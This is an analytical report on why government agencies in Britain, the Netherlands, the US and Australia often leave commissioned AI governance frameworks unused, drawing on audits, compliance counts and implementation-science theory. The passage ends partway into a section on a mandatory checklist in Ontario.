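# Why government agencies leave commissioned AI governance frameworks unused, and what predicts uptake

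## What a commissioned framework is and what counts as adopting it

A commissioned framework is a set of principles, an assessment, a standard or a procedure that one part of government orders for agencies to use on their AI or data. It may come from outsiders, such as a university or research institute, or from a central unit inside government. Governments in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States have ordered many such frameworks since the late 2010s, as agencies began using algorithms in prison safety, hiring and other work that directly affects people. Many agencies make little or no use of the frameworks they receive.

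AI governance within an organisation is the set of rules, routines and technical tools that managers use to keep its use of AI lawful, in line with its aims, and consistent with the ethical principles it has accepted. Data governance sets out who may make decisions about the data those systems use, which quality and format standards apply, who may share the data, and who checks. The two overlap because AI systems use and produce data, but a hospital with well-kept records can still buy a triage model that nobody has tested. In *The Path to Becoming a Data-Driven Public Sector*, the OECD argues for a coherent approach to data governance across government. This aim helps explain why central bodies commission frameworks for agencies they do not run.

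### Four kinds of framework

Principles are the loosest kind of framework. They consist of a short list of values, with some explanation of what each means for a project. The UK Ministry of Justice, which is responsible for courts and prisons in England and Wales, developed a set called SAFE-D with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The ministry's *Principles to Practice* (2025) reports that Turing researchers began the work in 2018 and that the ministry launched the finished framework in June 2025. Because a list of values gives data scientists little to act on in their daily work, the framework also contains activities and questionnaires for designing, developing and deploying a system.

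An impact assessment is a structured set of questions that a team answers about one AI system, ideally before anyone uses it, to find possible harms. Utrecht University produced the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) in 2021, commissioned by the Dutch interior ministry, and public bodies later applied it to 15 of their algorithms, according to the Government of the Netherlands.

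A register or inventory is a public list of the AI systems or algorithms that agencies use, and a transparency record is a single entry in one. The UK's template for these records is the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (ATRS, 2023), which is compulsory for central departments and voluntary elsewhere.

Internal roles and review procedures determine who in an agency decides about AI and who must review a system before they do. The American example is the White House budget office (OMB) memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It gave every agency head 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer and larger agencies 90 days to convene a governance board, according to Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy*. The Chief AI Officer must set up an independent review of "high-impact"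 systems, roughly those that could seriously affect people, before anyone accepts the risk of running them.

### Who orders, who writes and who uses

Usually, one group orders a framework, another writes it, and a third is expected to use it. Those who order it are senior or central officials. They answer to legislators, auditors and the press when an algorithm goes wrong, and they can sign a contract, but they rarely build systems. The writers need to know ethics, law and machine learning and have months to spare, and institutes tend to have more such people than ministries do. The expected users are project teams, buyers and caseworkers, who already have other deadlines to meet.

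The Alan Turing Institute produced *Process Based Governance in Action* (2023) for the UK Department for Business & Trade, prompted by advice from the Government Internal Audit Agency and by department leaders who wanted clearer control over AI. The guide is more than 160 pages long and is meant for all staff who develop, buy or use AI or make strategic decisions about it. In the United States, Department of Defense leaders asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, for ethical principles covering both combat and non-combat systems. The board produced its *AI Principles* in response.

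It can be unclear who wrote a commissioned framework. The Ministry of Justice calls its framework "co-produced", and frontline staff and senior managers attended workshops on it. According to the notice on the published materials, The Alan Turing Institute's *SAFE-D Principles (text only)* (2025), the institute produced them through "an extended engagement" with ministry personnel. These descriptions can both be true, but the difference starts to matter once the researchers have left and someone in the ministry has to defend the time spent using the framework.

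Central units sometimes write the framework themselves and ask users for feedback. The UK's central digital unit, the Government Digital Service, gathered feedback from more than 100 people across government for its new Data and AI Ethics Framework (*Building trust in data and AI*, 2025). This brings the writers closer to the users, but a gap remains because the intended audience includes developers, statisticians, project managers and procurement staff across the whole public sector.

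Those users seldom face only one framework. An older UK government page, *Data ethics and AI guidance landscape*, lists eleven domestic guides, each from a different organisation, with separate columns for the creator and the intended reader. The current list, the Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance, best practice and standards*, includes both central and departmental ethics frameworks and describes them as complementary. The Ministry of Justice (2025) published another AI framework, for engineers, six months after the SAFE-D launch, to be used alongside the first. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, counted 94 government-wide AI requirements as of July 2025, and ten oversight or advisory groups.

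### From publication to effect

Five things must happen before a published framework makes a lasting difference. Staff must know about it. The agency must adopt it, which means formally deciding to use it. Someone must apply it to real systems. Applying it must change a decision, whether by delaying a launch, adding a check or stopping a purchase. The practice must then continue after the people who started it leave.

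Uptake means using a framework on real systems in a way that can affect decisions about them. An agency can therefore adopt a framework without any uptake. If a team fills in an impact assessment the week after launch, when nobody is willing to change anything, the result is paper compliance, meaning that the required document exists but the agency behaves as before.

The UK's digital unit updated its data ethics framework in 2020 after finding "little awareness" of the previous version across government, Computer Weekly reported. By March 2025, staff could not easily tell which guidance to follow because there was so much of it and it was poorly signposted, according to Think Digital Partners' *GDS updating Data Ethics Framework* (2025).

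The Department of Defense's February 2020 announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, is an example of purely formal adoption. It followed 15 months of consultation. A formal decision does not change any system by itself. JAIC's *A Closer Look* explains that the department gave the job of coordinating implementation to another body, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC).

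Whether anyone then applies a framework to a particular system can depend on how officials classify that system. In August 2026 the US Office of Personnel Management, the federal human resources agency, said that AI tools that help evaluate job applicants likely fall outside the "high-impact" category, which requires extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That reading may well be right, but it means an agency can adopt every rule on high-impact AI and apply none of them to a hiring tool it uses.

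Changes to decisions are harder to see from outside. The Ministry of Justice has begun testing its framework on several projects, including the Violence in Prisons Estimator, which estimates how many violent incidents each person in custody is at risk of being involved in over the next year. The lead data scientist credits the reviews with giving partners assurance and producing plans to monitor the tool. A monitoring plan is a modest change. Assurance is weaker evidence that the framework changed decisions, because a team can give it about a system it would have built the same way without a review. M-25-21 sets a sharper test, at least on paper, by requiring an agency to stop using a high-impact system if it cannot properly mitigate the risks.

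Some frameworks account for staff turnover. The ATRS guidance recommends a team email address so the contact still works after someone leaves, and US agencies must notify OMB within 30 days when the Chief AI Officer changes or the post becomes vacant. Neither measure helps if the job changes. The Trump administration kept the Chief AI Officer role it inherited from the Biden administration's guidance, but an April 2025 fact sheet recast the officers as "change agents and AI advocates", MeriTalk reported.

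Health researchers have long dealt with good treatments that clinics ignore, and they measure these stages separately. Two schemes for doing so are Enola Proctor's list of implementation outcomes and RE-AIM. The review *RE-AIM Planning and Evaluation Framework* describes adoption, implementation and maintenance as distinct dimensions. In one of its examples, primary care clinics that had received theory-based training and support were at first more successful at using a computer tool for lifestyle advice, but the advantage faded over 24 months.

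Researchers measure the later stages least. *Optimising the implementation of digital-supported interventions* looked at 27 studies of digital programmes for heart patients and found that researchers had reported on average 54% of the recommended items on adoption, 36% of those on implementation and 11% of those on maintenance.

Definitions of adoption also vary. *Dissemination of an evidence-based motivational interviewing brief intervention for substance use disorders*, the protocol for a US trial among HIV service organisations, counts opening an email as "exploration" and downloading the manual or enrolling in online training as "adoption". The whole organisation counts as an adopter if one staff member downloads the manual or enrols. By this definition, a ministry would have adopted a governance framework once one analyst had downloaded it.

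### How small losses add up

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 agencies receive a framework and that 80% of those reaching each step get past it.

| Step | Agencies left, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Staff know of the framework | 80 |
| The agency adopts it | 64 |
| Staff apply it to real systems | 51 |
| It alters a decision | 41 |
| It survives staff changes | 33 |

If 80% of the agencies that reach each of five steps pass it, about 33% complete all five (0.8⁵ = 0.328). About two-thirds drop out, even though most pass at each step. For half to complete all five, the pass rate at each step would have to be about 87%.

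This way of thinking goes back to Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's 1973 book *Implementation*, about a federal jobs project in Oakland, California. O'Toole (2011) recounts in *The EDA in Oakland* that the project had money, local goodwill and little open conflict, but after several years almost nothing had happened in practice. Pressman and Wildavsky blamed the sheer number of ordinary approvals and agreements the project needed.

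Alexander (1989) re-examined the Oakland model in *Improbable Implementation* and concluded that its result depended on its assumptions and that its probabilities had no empirical basis. The 80% used above has no empirical basis either. If it is the share of all agencies able to pass a given step, rather than the share of those that reach it, the result depends on how much the groups able to pass each step overlap. If the same 80 of 100 agencies can pass every step, 80 finish, but if a different 20 fail at each step, none do. Repeated attempts also change the result. An agency with two independent attempts at each step, each with an 80% chance of success, passes the step 96% of the time, and about 82 in 100 agencies then reach the end.

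### Five candidate explanations

Researchers and officials offer five main reasons why agencies drop out along the way. More than one may hold in the same agency.

1. Too little capacity. The agency lacks the staff, time, money or expertise that the framework demands.
2. Poor fit with existing work. The framework duplicates or cuts across procedures that teams already follow, such as procurement or data protection checks, so using it means doing a job twice or in the wrong order.
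3. No enforced duty. Either there is no mandate, meaning a binding instruction to use the framework, or there is one and nobody checks.
4. Commissioning for appearance. Leaders order a framework to look responsible, and its existence serves that purpose whether or not staff open it. Organisation theorists call the result decoupling: a lasting gap between formal policies and daily work.
5. Front-line workload. Street-level bureaucrats, the public employees who deal directly with people or cases and have some freedom in applying rules, are short of time and put the case in front of them ahead of the form.

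### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Auditors who count published records or completed assessments can report how many agencies produced a document, but seldom why the others did not or whether the document changed anything. Theory can suggest mechanisms to look for, but a plausible mechanism may not be the one at work in a given ministry. Watching what officials do with a form is probably the best way to catch paper compliance, but fieldworkers can watch only a few offices, and those may be unusual.

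Comparing agencies before and after a mandate, or under the same mandate, brings researchers closer to identifying causes, though mandates tend to come with money, deadlines and political attention, and it is hard to separate their effects. Case reports describe a single framework in more detail than counts can, but their writers often worked on the project, and people report successes more readily than failures. Both are reasons for caution about the Dutch government's statement that participants in the FRAIA pilots were "always positively surprised".

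Surveys can cover many officials and show which determinants, the conditions that make uptake more or less likely, are correlated with reported use. But respondents may overstate their use, and the direction of causation can be unclear. If use is correlated with leadership support, for example, that could be partly because leaders come to support a framework their staff already like. Experiments give the strongest evidence of cause because they randomly assign which officials or governments receive something. But researchers can test only what they are able to randomise, often something as small as a letter or a briefing, and experiments rarely last long enough to show what happens when the staff change.

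## How often agencies comply: audits and counts

Published compliance rates for government AI rules range from about 5% to 100%. Agencies do differ, but much of that range comes from differences in how many agencies or systems the person counting believes the rule covers. For the main rules discussed here, neither the US nor the Australian government published a list of the bodies that had to comply, so researchers drew up their own.

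### Three American laws, line by line

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), a Stanford study, was the first systematic count of how far US agencies had followed federal AI law. It covered the AI in Government Act of 2020 and two executive orders from Donald Trump's first term, one from 2019 on American leadership in AI and one from 2020 on trustworthy AI in government. The researchers listed every instruction to a federal body, such as "shall publish" or "shall review", which gave them 45 requirements. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for signs that someone had carried out each one. Where a requirement was vague, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

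The researchers could confirm that agencies had implemented about 27% of the 45 requirements. Agencies had missed the deadline on another 16%, and the researchers could not determine the status of the remaining 58%. The paper counts 11 requirements as implemented, though 27% of 45 is about 12, and a summary table appears to swap the columns for "implemented" and "not implemented". The text is the better guide because it reports that agencies met none of the four requirements with deadlines in the AI in Government Act, which would be impossible if the table's figures were correct.

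Agencies may have done a lot of this work out of public view, so 73% is not a fair estimate of the failure rate. But these laws were partly meant to make federal AI work visible, and a requirement has failed at that purpose if even determined researchers cannot check whether agencies met it.

Several of the missed requirements belonged to central bodies rather than to ordinary agencies. The Office of Personnel Management had not created a job category for AI specialists or estimated how many the government needed. The White House's Office of Management and Budget had not issued the guidance on buying and using AI that agencies were waiting for, and its memo on how agencies should approach regulating AI had come out about 16 months late.

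The OMB memo also told agencies with regulatory powers to publish an AI plan by May 2021, using a template, but it did not name those agencies. Lawrence and colleagues asked a member of the White House committee that was supposed to decide, got no answer, and compiled their own list of 41. By November 2022 five of the 41 had published a plan, but this count does not reflect how much the plans contained. The Department of Energy had written "None" in every section of its plan, while the Department of Health and Human Services had identified 11 statutes that let it regulate AI directly or indirectly, more than 32 ongoing collections of AI-related information, 10 barriers to the use of AI and four planned regulatory actions.

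### Inventories and the size of the agency

The 2020 order covered far more agencies and required them to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. Later guidance set March 2022 as the date for posting it. The Stanford team started from a directory of 278 federal bodies, removed those the order exempted (defence, intelligence and independent regulators) and searched for inventories from the remaining 220. They counted a body as compliant if its uses appeared in its parent department's inventory.

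| Agencies counted | With an inventory | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52 | 220 | 24% |
| More than 400 employees | 47 | 125 | 38% |
| 400 employees or fewer | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Known to have used AI | 26 | 49 | 53% |

The row for small agencies is calculated from the published figures (52 − 47 = 5 and 220 − 125 = 95). Large agencies were about seven times as likely as small ones to have an inventory. Small agencies may have lacked the staff to do the work, or they may have had less AI. The order did not specify whether agencies with nothing to list had to report that, and readers cannot tell from these figures whether a small agency without an inventory had no AI or ignored the rule.

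The last row avoids part of this problem. An earlier study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, had looked for AI at 142 of the most significant agencies. Of 49 agencies where it had found AI, 23 had no inventory. The best estimate of compliance among agencies with something to report is therefore probably about half, although the evidence of AI use dated from 2019 and some agencies may have dropped their systems since. The compliance rate is more than twice as high when only agencies known to use AI are counted.

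The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, similarly reports that smaller organisations more often lag on transparency about AI because they have little capacity left to manage the technology once they have started using it. The authority was writing about organisations in general, including private ones, so this supports the capacity explanation only loosely.

After the Stanford team released its first findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation that they had no AI to list. All but one of the late publishers the team knew of were subject to the Chief Financial Officers Act, which gives OMB more authority over an agency's financial management. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that White House attention matters. Public embarrassment could also explain the late postings, and agencies probably faced both at once.

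### What federal auditors found next

Unlike the academics, GAO's auditors could interview officials and check their data. In December 2023 GAO reported on 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty had listed a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, and the other three said they had none. This is a much better result than 52 out of 220, but these are the biggest departments, and several had published an inventory or explanation only after the Stanford search ended.

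Only five of the 20 inventories were complete and accurate for every use. Some left out required information, such as whether a system was planned or already running, and two listed tools that the agencies later decided were not AI. Ten of the 23 agencies had met all the AI requirements specific to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt.

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies and reported that three agencies had implemented four of them by July 2025. Status notes from 2024 show four recommendations to the same three agencies already closed by that summer, so the total seems not to have changed in a year. One of the four recommended that OMB publish a timetable for its AI guidance. GAO closed it because President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI contained a timetable. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, which weakens the case for counting the recommendation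 as implemented.

By the summer of 2024, GAO had not closed any of the 15 recommendations to fix an inventory, though some agencies had tried to carry them out. The Department of Homeland Security submitted its 2023 inventory, but GAO found that gaps remained. The Department of Transportation submitted one that followed an earlier year's instructions. The Treasury said it would comply once OMB published the final reporting guidance.

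It is hard to blame the Treasury for that, because officials who fill in an inventory before the instructions are final may have to redo it. Some requirements were impossible to meet on time. GAO explained that agencies could not write plans for following OMB's guidance on buying and using AI until OMB issued it. GAO had also recommended that the White House science office tell agencies which of them had to write the regulatory plans described above, the list the Stanford researchers had asked for. The office disagreed, and as of July 2024 GAO had heard nothing further.

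OMB issued its main Biden-era memo on AI governance, M-24-10, in March 2024 and its memo on buying AI, M-24-18, that September. In April 2025 it replaced them with M-25-21 and M-25-22, respectively. The purchasing memo had been in place for only about six months, so agencies that spent the winter preparing to follow it had little time to use it, and agencies that ignored it lost nothing. Lawrence and colleagues had already suggested that officials may put less work into a policy they do not expect to last, in discussing the 2020 order that Trump signed after losing that year's election. The duty to publish inventories has been more durable because Congress wrote it into law at the end of 2022.

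The turnover also makes it difficult to say whether compliance is improving, because counts from 2022 and 2026 measure compliance with different rules. M-25-21 applies its strictest requirements only to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. Agencies apply this test to their own systems, so they help determine how many are counted.

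For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO looked closely at 13 AI purchases by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency. OMB wanted agencies to share what they learned from buying AI through an online repository that GSA would develop, but none of the four was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases. Officials at all four told GAO they were not prepared to share any lessons, because their own agencies' policies did not require them to collect them.

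So the agency responsible for the repository had no internal rule that would generate material for it. OMB's guidance does not seem to affect purchasing officers until their agency repeats it in its own policy. This explanation is tentative, because GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety and they do not represent federal purchasing as a whole. Officials may also have cited their policy because that was easier than telling an auditor they didn't think the work was worth the time. All four agencies agreed to change their policies, which will test the explanation.

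### One Australian rule, three compliance rates

In Australia, academics and a central agency each counted the AI statements required by the same federal policy. They did so within a few months of each other and reached very different results. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which sets federal digital policy, issued the policy on responsible AI in 2024. It required most federal bodies to name an accountable official and, by February 2025, to publish a statement explaining how they use AI. The policy only encouraged government corporations to comply, exempted defence and intelligence, and set no penalties.

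Bello y Villarino, Sinclair and Weatherall (2025), in *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI*, looked for statements from 224 bodies about six months after the deadline. A quick search found 29. A deeper one found links to 101, which they described as a compliance rate of around 45%. They acknowledged that the 224, which came from a general list of federal bodies, included some that the policy did not bind. Some bodies might also have shared a single statement.

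After that article came out, the DTA gave the researchers its own list of 92 bodies. The researchers understood from the DTA that these were all the bodies it considered bound by the policy, and that every one had complied. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026) compares this list with what the researchers could find themselves. One listed body, the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, had stopped operating in 2014, and they found neither a website nor a statement for it. Several others served Parliament and, in the researchers' view, fell outside the policy.

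Twenty-three bodies had published statements without appearing on the DTA's list. A few had clearly volunteered, but the researchers could see no reason why the policy would not apply to most of them. They also found no statement for 30 bodies that the policy might cover, including the Reserve Bank, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority and the National Disability Insurance Agency.

| Denominator | With a statement | Total | Rate |
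|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies on the DTA's list | 92 | 92 | 100% |
| General list of federal bodies | 101 | 224 | 45% |
| DTA's list without the closed agency, plus the 30 | 91 | 121 | 75% |

The last row is an illustration, not a finding by the researchers. It treats all 30 bodies as bound, which is probably too strict, and leaves out the 23 that published without being on the list. Adding those 23 would raise the rate to 79%, so a compliance rate of three-quarters or a little more seems a reasonable guess. The 45% is too low because it counts bodies that had no duty to comply. The 100% is even less reliable if the DTA built its list from the statements agencies sent in, because that would have almost guaranteed the result.

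The statements vary widely. Weatherall and colleagues read all 110 that they eventually collected. In fourteen, the body said it used no AI, and in another five the researchers could not tell whether it did. The DTA's standard requires agencies to cover uses in which the public deals directly with AI, or is significantly affected by it, without human review. Fourteen statements did not address human oversight, and seven of those came from bodies that used AI. Eight bodies that used AI did not say they had appointed an accountable official.

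Another 19 statements repeated or paraphrased the standard's wording on public interaction. The Treasury's, for example, says it does not use AI that the public may interact with or be significantly affected by without human intervention. This could mean that nobody outside the Treasury deals with its AI, or that people do and staff check the results. The researchers blame the standard for combining separate questions, and that seems right, because an official who copies its wording has met the requirement as written.

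Other statements show that agencies could have written much more useful ones with little extra effort. IP Australia, which handles patents and trade marks, said it has a fully automated tool that checks trade marks and deals directly with the public. The Australian Federal Police, by contrast, wrote that it was "exploring opportunities to enrich data", which might mean cleaning up a recording or predicting who will commit a crime. In December 2025 the DTA began requiring agencies to keep a register of certain AI uses and assess their impact, but it did not require them to describe the register or the assessments in their public statements.

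Automated decisions include those made by simple programs, such as ones that calculate a payment from a formula in the law, as well as those made by AI. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's freedom-of-information regulator, holds that agencies should already be publishing information about them. For *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* (January 2026), OAIC staff searched the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Four disclosed in their freedom-of-information material that they did so, nine referred to automated decisions without confirming that they made any, and ten did not mention them. None had published guidelines or policies on the subject.

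That gives a disclosure rate of 17%. But OAIC points out that authority to automate does not prove use. Outside sources such as media reports and independent reviews suggested that only two of the 19 non-disclosing agencies were likely to be automating decisions. If those two and the four that disclosed were the only users, the rate would be four out of six, or 67%. That figure is generous, because it assumes that agencies are not automating decisions if outside sources show no sign of it.

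One of the review's cases shows that an agency can satisfy one transparency rule without telling the public about its automated decisions. According to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, a regulator said in its AI statement that it did not use AI without human oversight. Other documents showed that its online portal calculated fees automatically. Both may be true, because a fee calculator need not be AI. But someone who had paid the wrong fee would not learn from the statement that the fee was calculated automatically. According to OAIC's *ICON alert edition 30*, the regulator revised its freedom-of-information guidelines later in 2026 to implement the review's recommendations.

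### The Dutch survey and register

Most of the counts so far check published documents to find which agencies are missing. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits central government, instead asked 70 government organisations what AI systems they were using or had used. They reported 433 systems, of which only 5%, or about 22, were in the national Algorithm Register. The organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the 433 systems.

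The 5% is a share of all 433 systems, including 141 that organisations had already stopped using and 167 that were still experiments. Leaving out both groups gives 125 systems, and even if every registered system were among them, the share would be under a fifth. About two-thirds of the systems mainly supported internal work, such as turning speech into text, and had no direct effect on citizens or businesses, so they would not be the most urgent to register. The low figure shows that the register gave the public a very incomplete picture of AI in central government, but not that organisations had broken a rule in the other 95% of cases.

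The missing risk assessments are more worrying, because an organisation can assess a system's risks without publishing anything. For 35% of the systems in use, organisations also could not say whether the system was meeting expectations, in some cases because nobody had set goals beforehand.

The Netherlands Court of Audit also found that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. The European Union's AI Act sets additional conditions for high-risk systems, so a low classification saves work. Most of the systems in the survey were labelled "minimal risk". Many of those labels are probably correct, since many of the systems were internal tools. But organisations classify their own systems, and a survey that relies on their answers cannot show which labels were chosen to avoid the extra work.

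Registration picked up in 2025, under pressure from parliament. In February the data protection authority praised the government's efforts but judged that progress on registration was still insufficient, leaving no adequate view of the riskier uses. In August the junior interior minister replied to parliament that central government organisations had agreed to register all their high-risk AI systems by the end of the year, and that the ministry was considering whether to make registration compulsory (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025).

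In a second letter on 9 September, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties reported that the register held 1,000 algorithms, up 48% from 675 on 1 January. The junior minister decided against a legal duty for the time being, citing growing awareness and plans for a version of the government's algorithm framework that independent auditors could use to check agencies.

The register has grown, but nobody has published a total for how many algorithms should be in it, so the share it covers is unknown. Its 1,000 entries cannot be compared with the 433 systems in the audit survey, because the register also includes algorithms that are not AI and entries from local government.

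In mid-2025 the Dutch finance ministry reported that the tax administration had no high-risk AI systems and 84 "impactful" algorithms, the next category down. The tax administration had dealt with 39 of these, or 46%. This produced only 35 published entries, partly because staff had grouped some algorithms together, so measuring progress by entries gives 42%. The difference would be large in an organisation that grouped its algorithms more freely. The ministry also warned that the number to be published could still change.

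Other targets were easier to meet. The infrastructure ministry, the Ministerie van IenW, told each part of its organisation to register its high-risk systems and at least one impactful algorithm in 2025, and left the rest until 2026. The climate ministry, the Ministerie van KGG, also wanted each organisation with impactful algorithms to register at least one by the end of 2025, and aimed for an up-to-date register by March 2026. Asking for one entry is a sensible way to make an organisation learn the procedure. But it also lets the organisation start with its least awkward algorithm, and a progress report that counted organisations with an entry would make registration look nearly complete.

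According to the economic affairs ministry (Ministerie van EZ), an organisation first lists all its algorithms, then decides their risk classes and which of them need a register entry. Organisations have an incentive to classify low, and a system moved down a class no longer needs an entry. It also drops out of the total anyone would use to measure progress, so an organisation could raise its compliance rate without registering anything.

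### What the counts miss

Some agencies look non-compliant because reviewers could not see or did not find their work. Weatherall and colleagues found no statement from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology in October 2025, then found one in November. They suspect it had been on the bureau's new website, which was still in testing when they searched the old one. US Customs and Border Protection left a facial recognition system for travellers out of the 2022 inventory, although the system was among the better documented uses of AI in the federal government. The agency had published six privacy assessments and a website about its biometric checks.

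The scope of inventories is uncertain within agencies as well as between them, and a long inventory can reflect a diligent official as much as heavy use. The Department of Energy's inventory listed 45 uses from three of its offices and laboratories, although another office in the department had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020. Lawrence and colleagues think it plausible that three offices had someone assigned to the task and the rest did not. At the Department of Commerce, the ocean and weather agency NOAA supplied 36 of the 49 listed uses. That may reflect how much AI NOAA has, or how keen it was to show Congress what it does with its funding.

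The quality of documents is harder to measure than whether they exist, and counting only whether they exist can lower their quality. If an agency knows that researchers will check for a document, the easiest response is to produce a short one. The Stanford team warned that its own measures would become unreliable if agencies treated them as the goal. The Dutch ministry has taken a better approach by asking the government's internal auditors to test whether register entries are accurate and complete. None of these counts measured how often an inventory, statement or register entry led an agency to delay, alter or stop a system.

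The counts are least useful for explaining why agencies don't comply. Lawrence and colleagues mainly attribute their results to a shortage of staff, expertise and leadership, made worse by vague rules, though they accept that other explanations could fit. The gap between large and small agencies is consistent with their view, but pressure from OMB could also explain it. The burst of late inventories suggests that OMB puts more pressure on the large departments, which would produce the same gap even if small agencies had all the staff they needed.

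## What implementation science says about uptake

Document counts do not explain why agencies fail to comply. Implementation science, which began largely in health care, studies why organisations leave proven practices unused and what leads them to start using them. It applies only partly to AI governance, because there is rarely trial evidence that an AI questionnaire prevents harm. Officials who ignore one may therefore not be rejecting a practice that works.

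### The Consolidated Framework, domain by domain

Damschroder, Aron and colleagues (2009), in *Fostering implementation of health services research findings into practice*, combined existing theories into one list of determinants, the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR). According to *Implementation science in nutrition practice* (2025), they started from 19 widely cited theories and merged the determinants that overlapped. Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues (2022), in *The updated Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research based on user feedback*, revised the list, partly to suit more kinds of setting. It now has 48 determinants, some of them subdivided, in five domains.

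The innovation domain covers the thing people are supposed to use: who produced it, the evidence that it works, its advantage over current practice, its complexity and cost, and whether staff can adapt it or try it on a small scale. For an AI framework, the question is whether a project team would think it better than the checks the team already does. Users of CFIR have to separate the innovation, such as an assessment form, from the temporary activities that introduce it, such as a launch workshop. If the workshops are popular, people may not notice that the form is poor until the workshops end.

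The outer setting consists of laws, outside funding, public pressure, performance targets and disruptive events. For a commissioned framework, the question is whether anyone outside the agency, such as an auditor or a journalist, would notice if the agency left it unused.

The inner setting is the agency itself. Some of its determinants, such as staffing levels, IT and culture, exist whatever the agency is trying to introduce. Others are specific to the framework: its fit with existing workflows, its priority compared with other initiatives, and the money, training and incentives that come with it. An agency with a generally healthy culture can still rank the framework below everything else, so it is useful to ask whether the assessment or the delivery deadline gives way when the two conflict.

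For the individuals domain, researchers identify who has which role and check whether they have the capability, opportunity and motivation to fill it. For example, they would ask whether the person completing the assessment has the skill and time to do it, and enough authority to delay a launch.

The last domain is the implementation process, the work of bringing the innovation into use. It includes planning, finding out what users need, testing in small steps, and reviewing the results. For an AI governance framework, the questions are who will get the agency from a published PDF to a first completed assessment, and how that person would find out that teams were stuck.

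CFIR does not weight its determinants or specify how they affect one another. A manager who worked through it would probably end up with a long list of faults and little idea of which to fix first.

### How a new practice takes hold

Three older theories make narrower claims about how people come to use something new. Normalization Process Theory, which May and Finch published in 2009, is about the work people do to make a practice routine. It grew out of a reanalysis of health care studies, according to *Understanding implementation context and social processes* (2022). Working definitions of its four kinds of work appear in *What helped and hindered implementation of an intervention package*, a study of efforts to reduce smoking in pregnancy. Applied to an AI assessment, they would look something like this:

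- Coherence: staff work out what the assessment is for and how it differs from the forms they already complete.
- Cognitive participation: they decide that it is worth doing and bring in the people they need, such as a lawyer or a caseworker.
- Collective action: they carry it out, which may mean getting error rates from a supplier.
- Reflexive monitoring: they judge whether it helped, and adjust it.

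People need not do the four kinds of work in order, and a team may understand what an assessment is for only after completing one. Every agency that receives the framework has to do all four for itself. The theory is therefore a useful corrective for commissioners, who may think the work is finished once the framework is published.

*A theory of organizational readiness for change* (Weiner, 2009) defines an organisation as ready for a change when its members share both a resolve to make it and a belief that together they can. Their resolve depends mostly on how much they value the change. Their confidence depends on what they think the change demands, whether they have the resources, and whether circumstances such as timing and internal politics allow it. Readiness applies to one change at a time. In Weiner's example, a health care organisation is ready for electronic records but not for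 a new appointment system. Similarly, an agency with excellent data scientists could be unready for an ethics review.

People may commit to a change because they want to, have to or feel they ought to, and Weiner regards wanting to as the highest level of commitment. Where readiness is low, Weiner expects staff to make little effort and show "compliant" use at best, which is close to paper compliance. A Swedish national study, *Managers' perceptions of organizational readiness for change within disability healthcare* (2025), suggests that readiness shifts over time and depends more on leaders' behaviour than Weiner proposed.

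In *The challenge of innovation implementation*, Klein and Sorra (1996) argued that consistent, high-quality use depends on how well an innovation fits users' values and on what they called implementation climate. Climate is employees' shared impression of how far their organisation expects, supports and rewards the use of a particular innovation. Employees can describe it accurately whatever they think of the innovation. A caseworker who dislikes an assessment, for example, can still report that managers reward people for completing it. Training, free time, rewards and checks all contribute to climate. In *The meaning and measurement of implementation climate*, Weiner, Belden and colleagues (2011) explain that strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

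Klein and Knight (2005), in *Innovation Implementation*, cite estimates that about half or more of attempts to introduce major technical or administrative changes fail, so an unused AI framework is not unusual. One obstacle they list is an early drop in performance, which happens because people learning a new practice have less time for their ordinary work. Managers who insist on the usual output during that period make staff more likely to give up.

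Under Klein and Sorra's theory, a mandate should improve the implementation climate if somebody checks compliance, because staff can see that their organisation expects them to use the framework. Under Weiner's theory, the same mandate produces "have to" commitment, which is weaker unless staff also come to value the assessment. Both could be right, since a mandate might increase the number of completed forms without making people complete them more carefully.

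Readiness and climate are also hard to act on. Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues removed both from CFIR's list of determinants in 2022 because researchers broadly agree that each results from several determinants but disagree about which ones. A manager whose survey shows that staff are "not ready" still has to find out whether they lack time, skill or belief in the governance framework.

### A mandatory checklist in Ontario

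Researchers also need to decide what counts as success. Proctor's 2011 list of implementation outcomes separates the success of an implementation effort from the success of the treatment, as *Ten years of implementation outcomes research* (2023) recounts. Its eight outcomes are acceptability, appropriateness, feasibility, adoption, fidelity (use as the designers intended), penetration (how far use has spread within the organisation), sustainability and cost.

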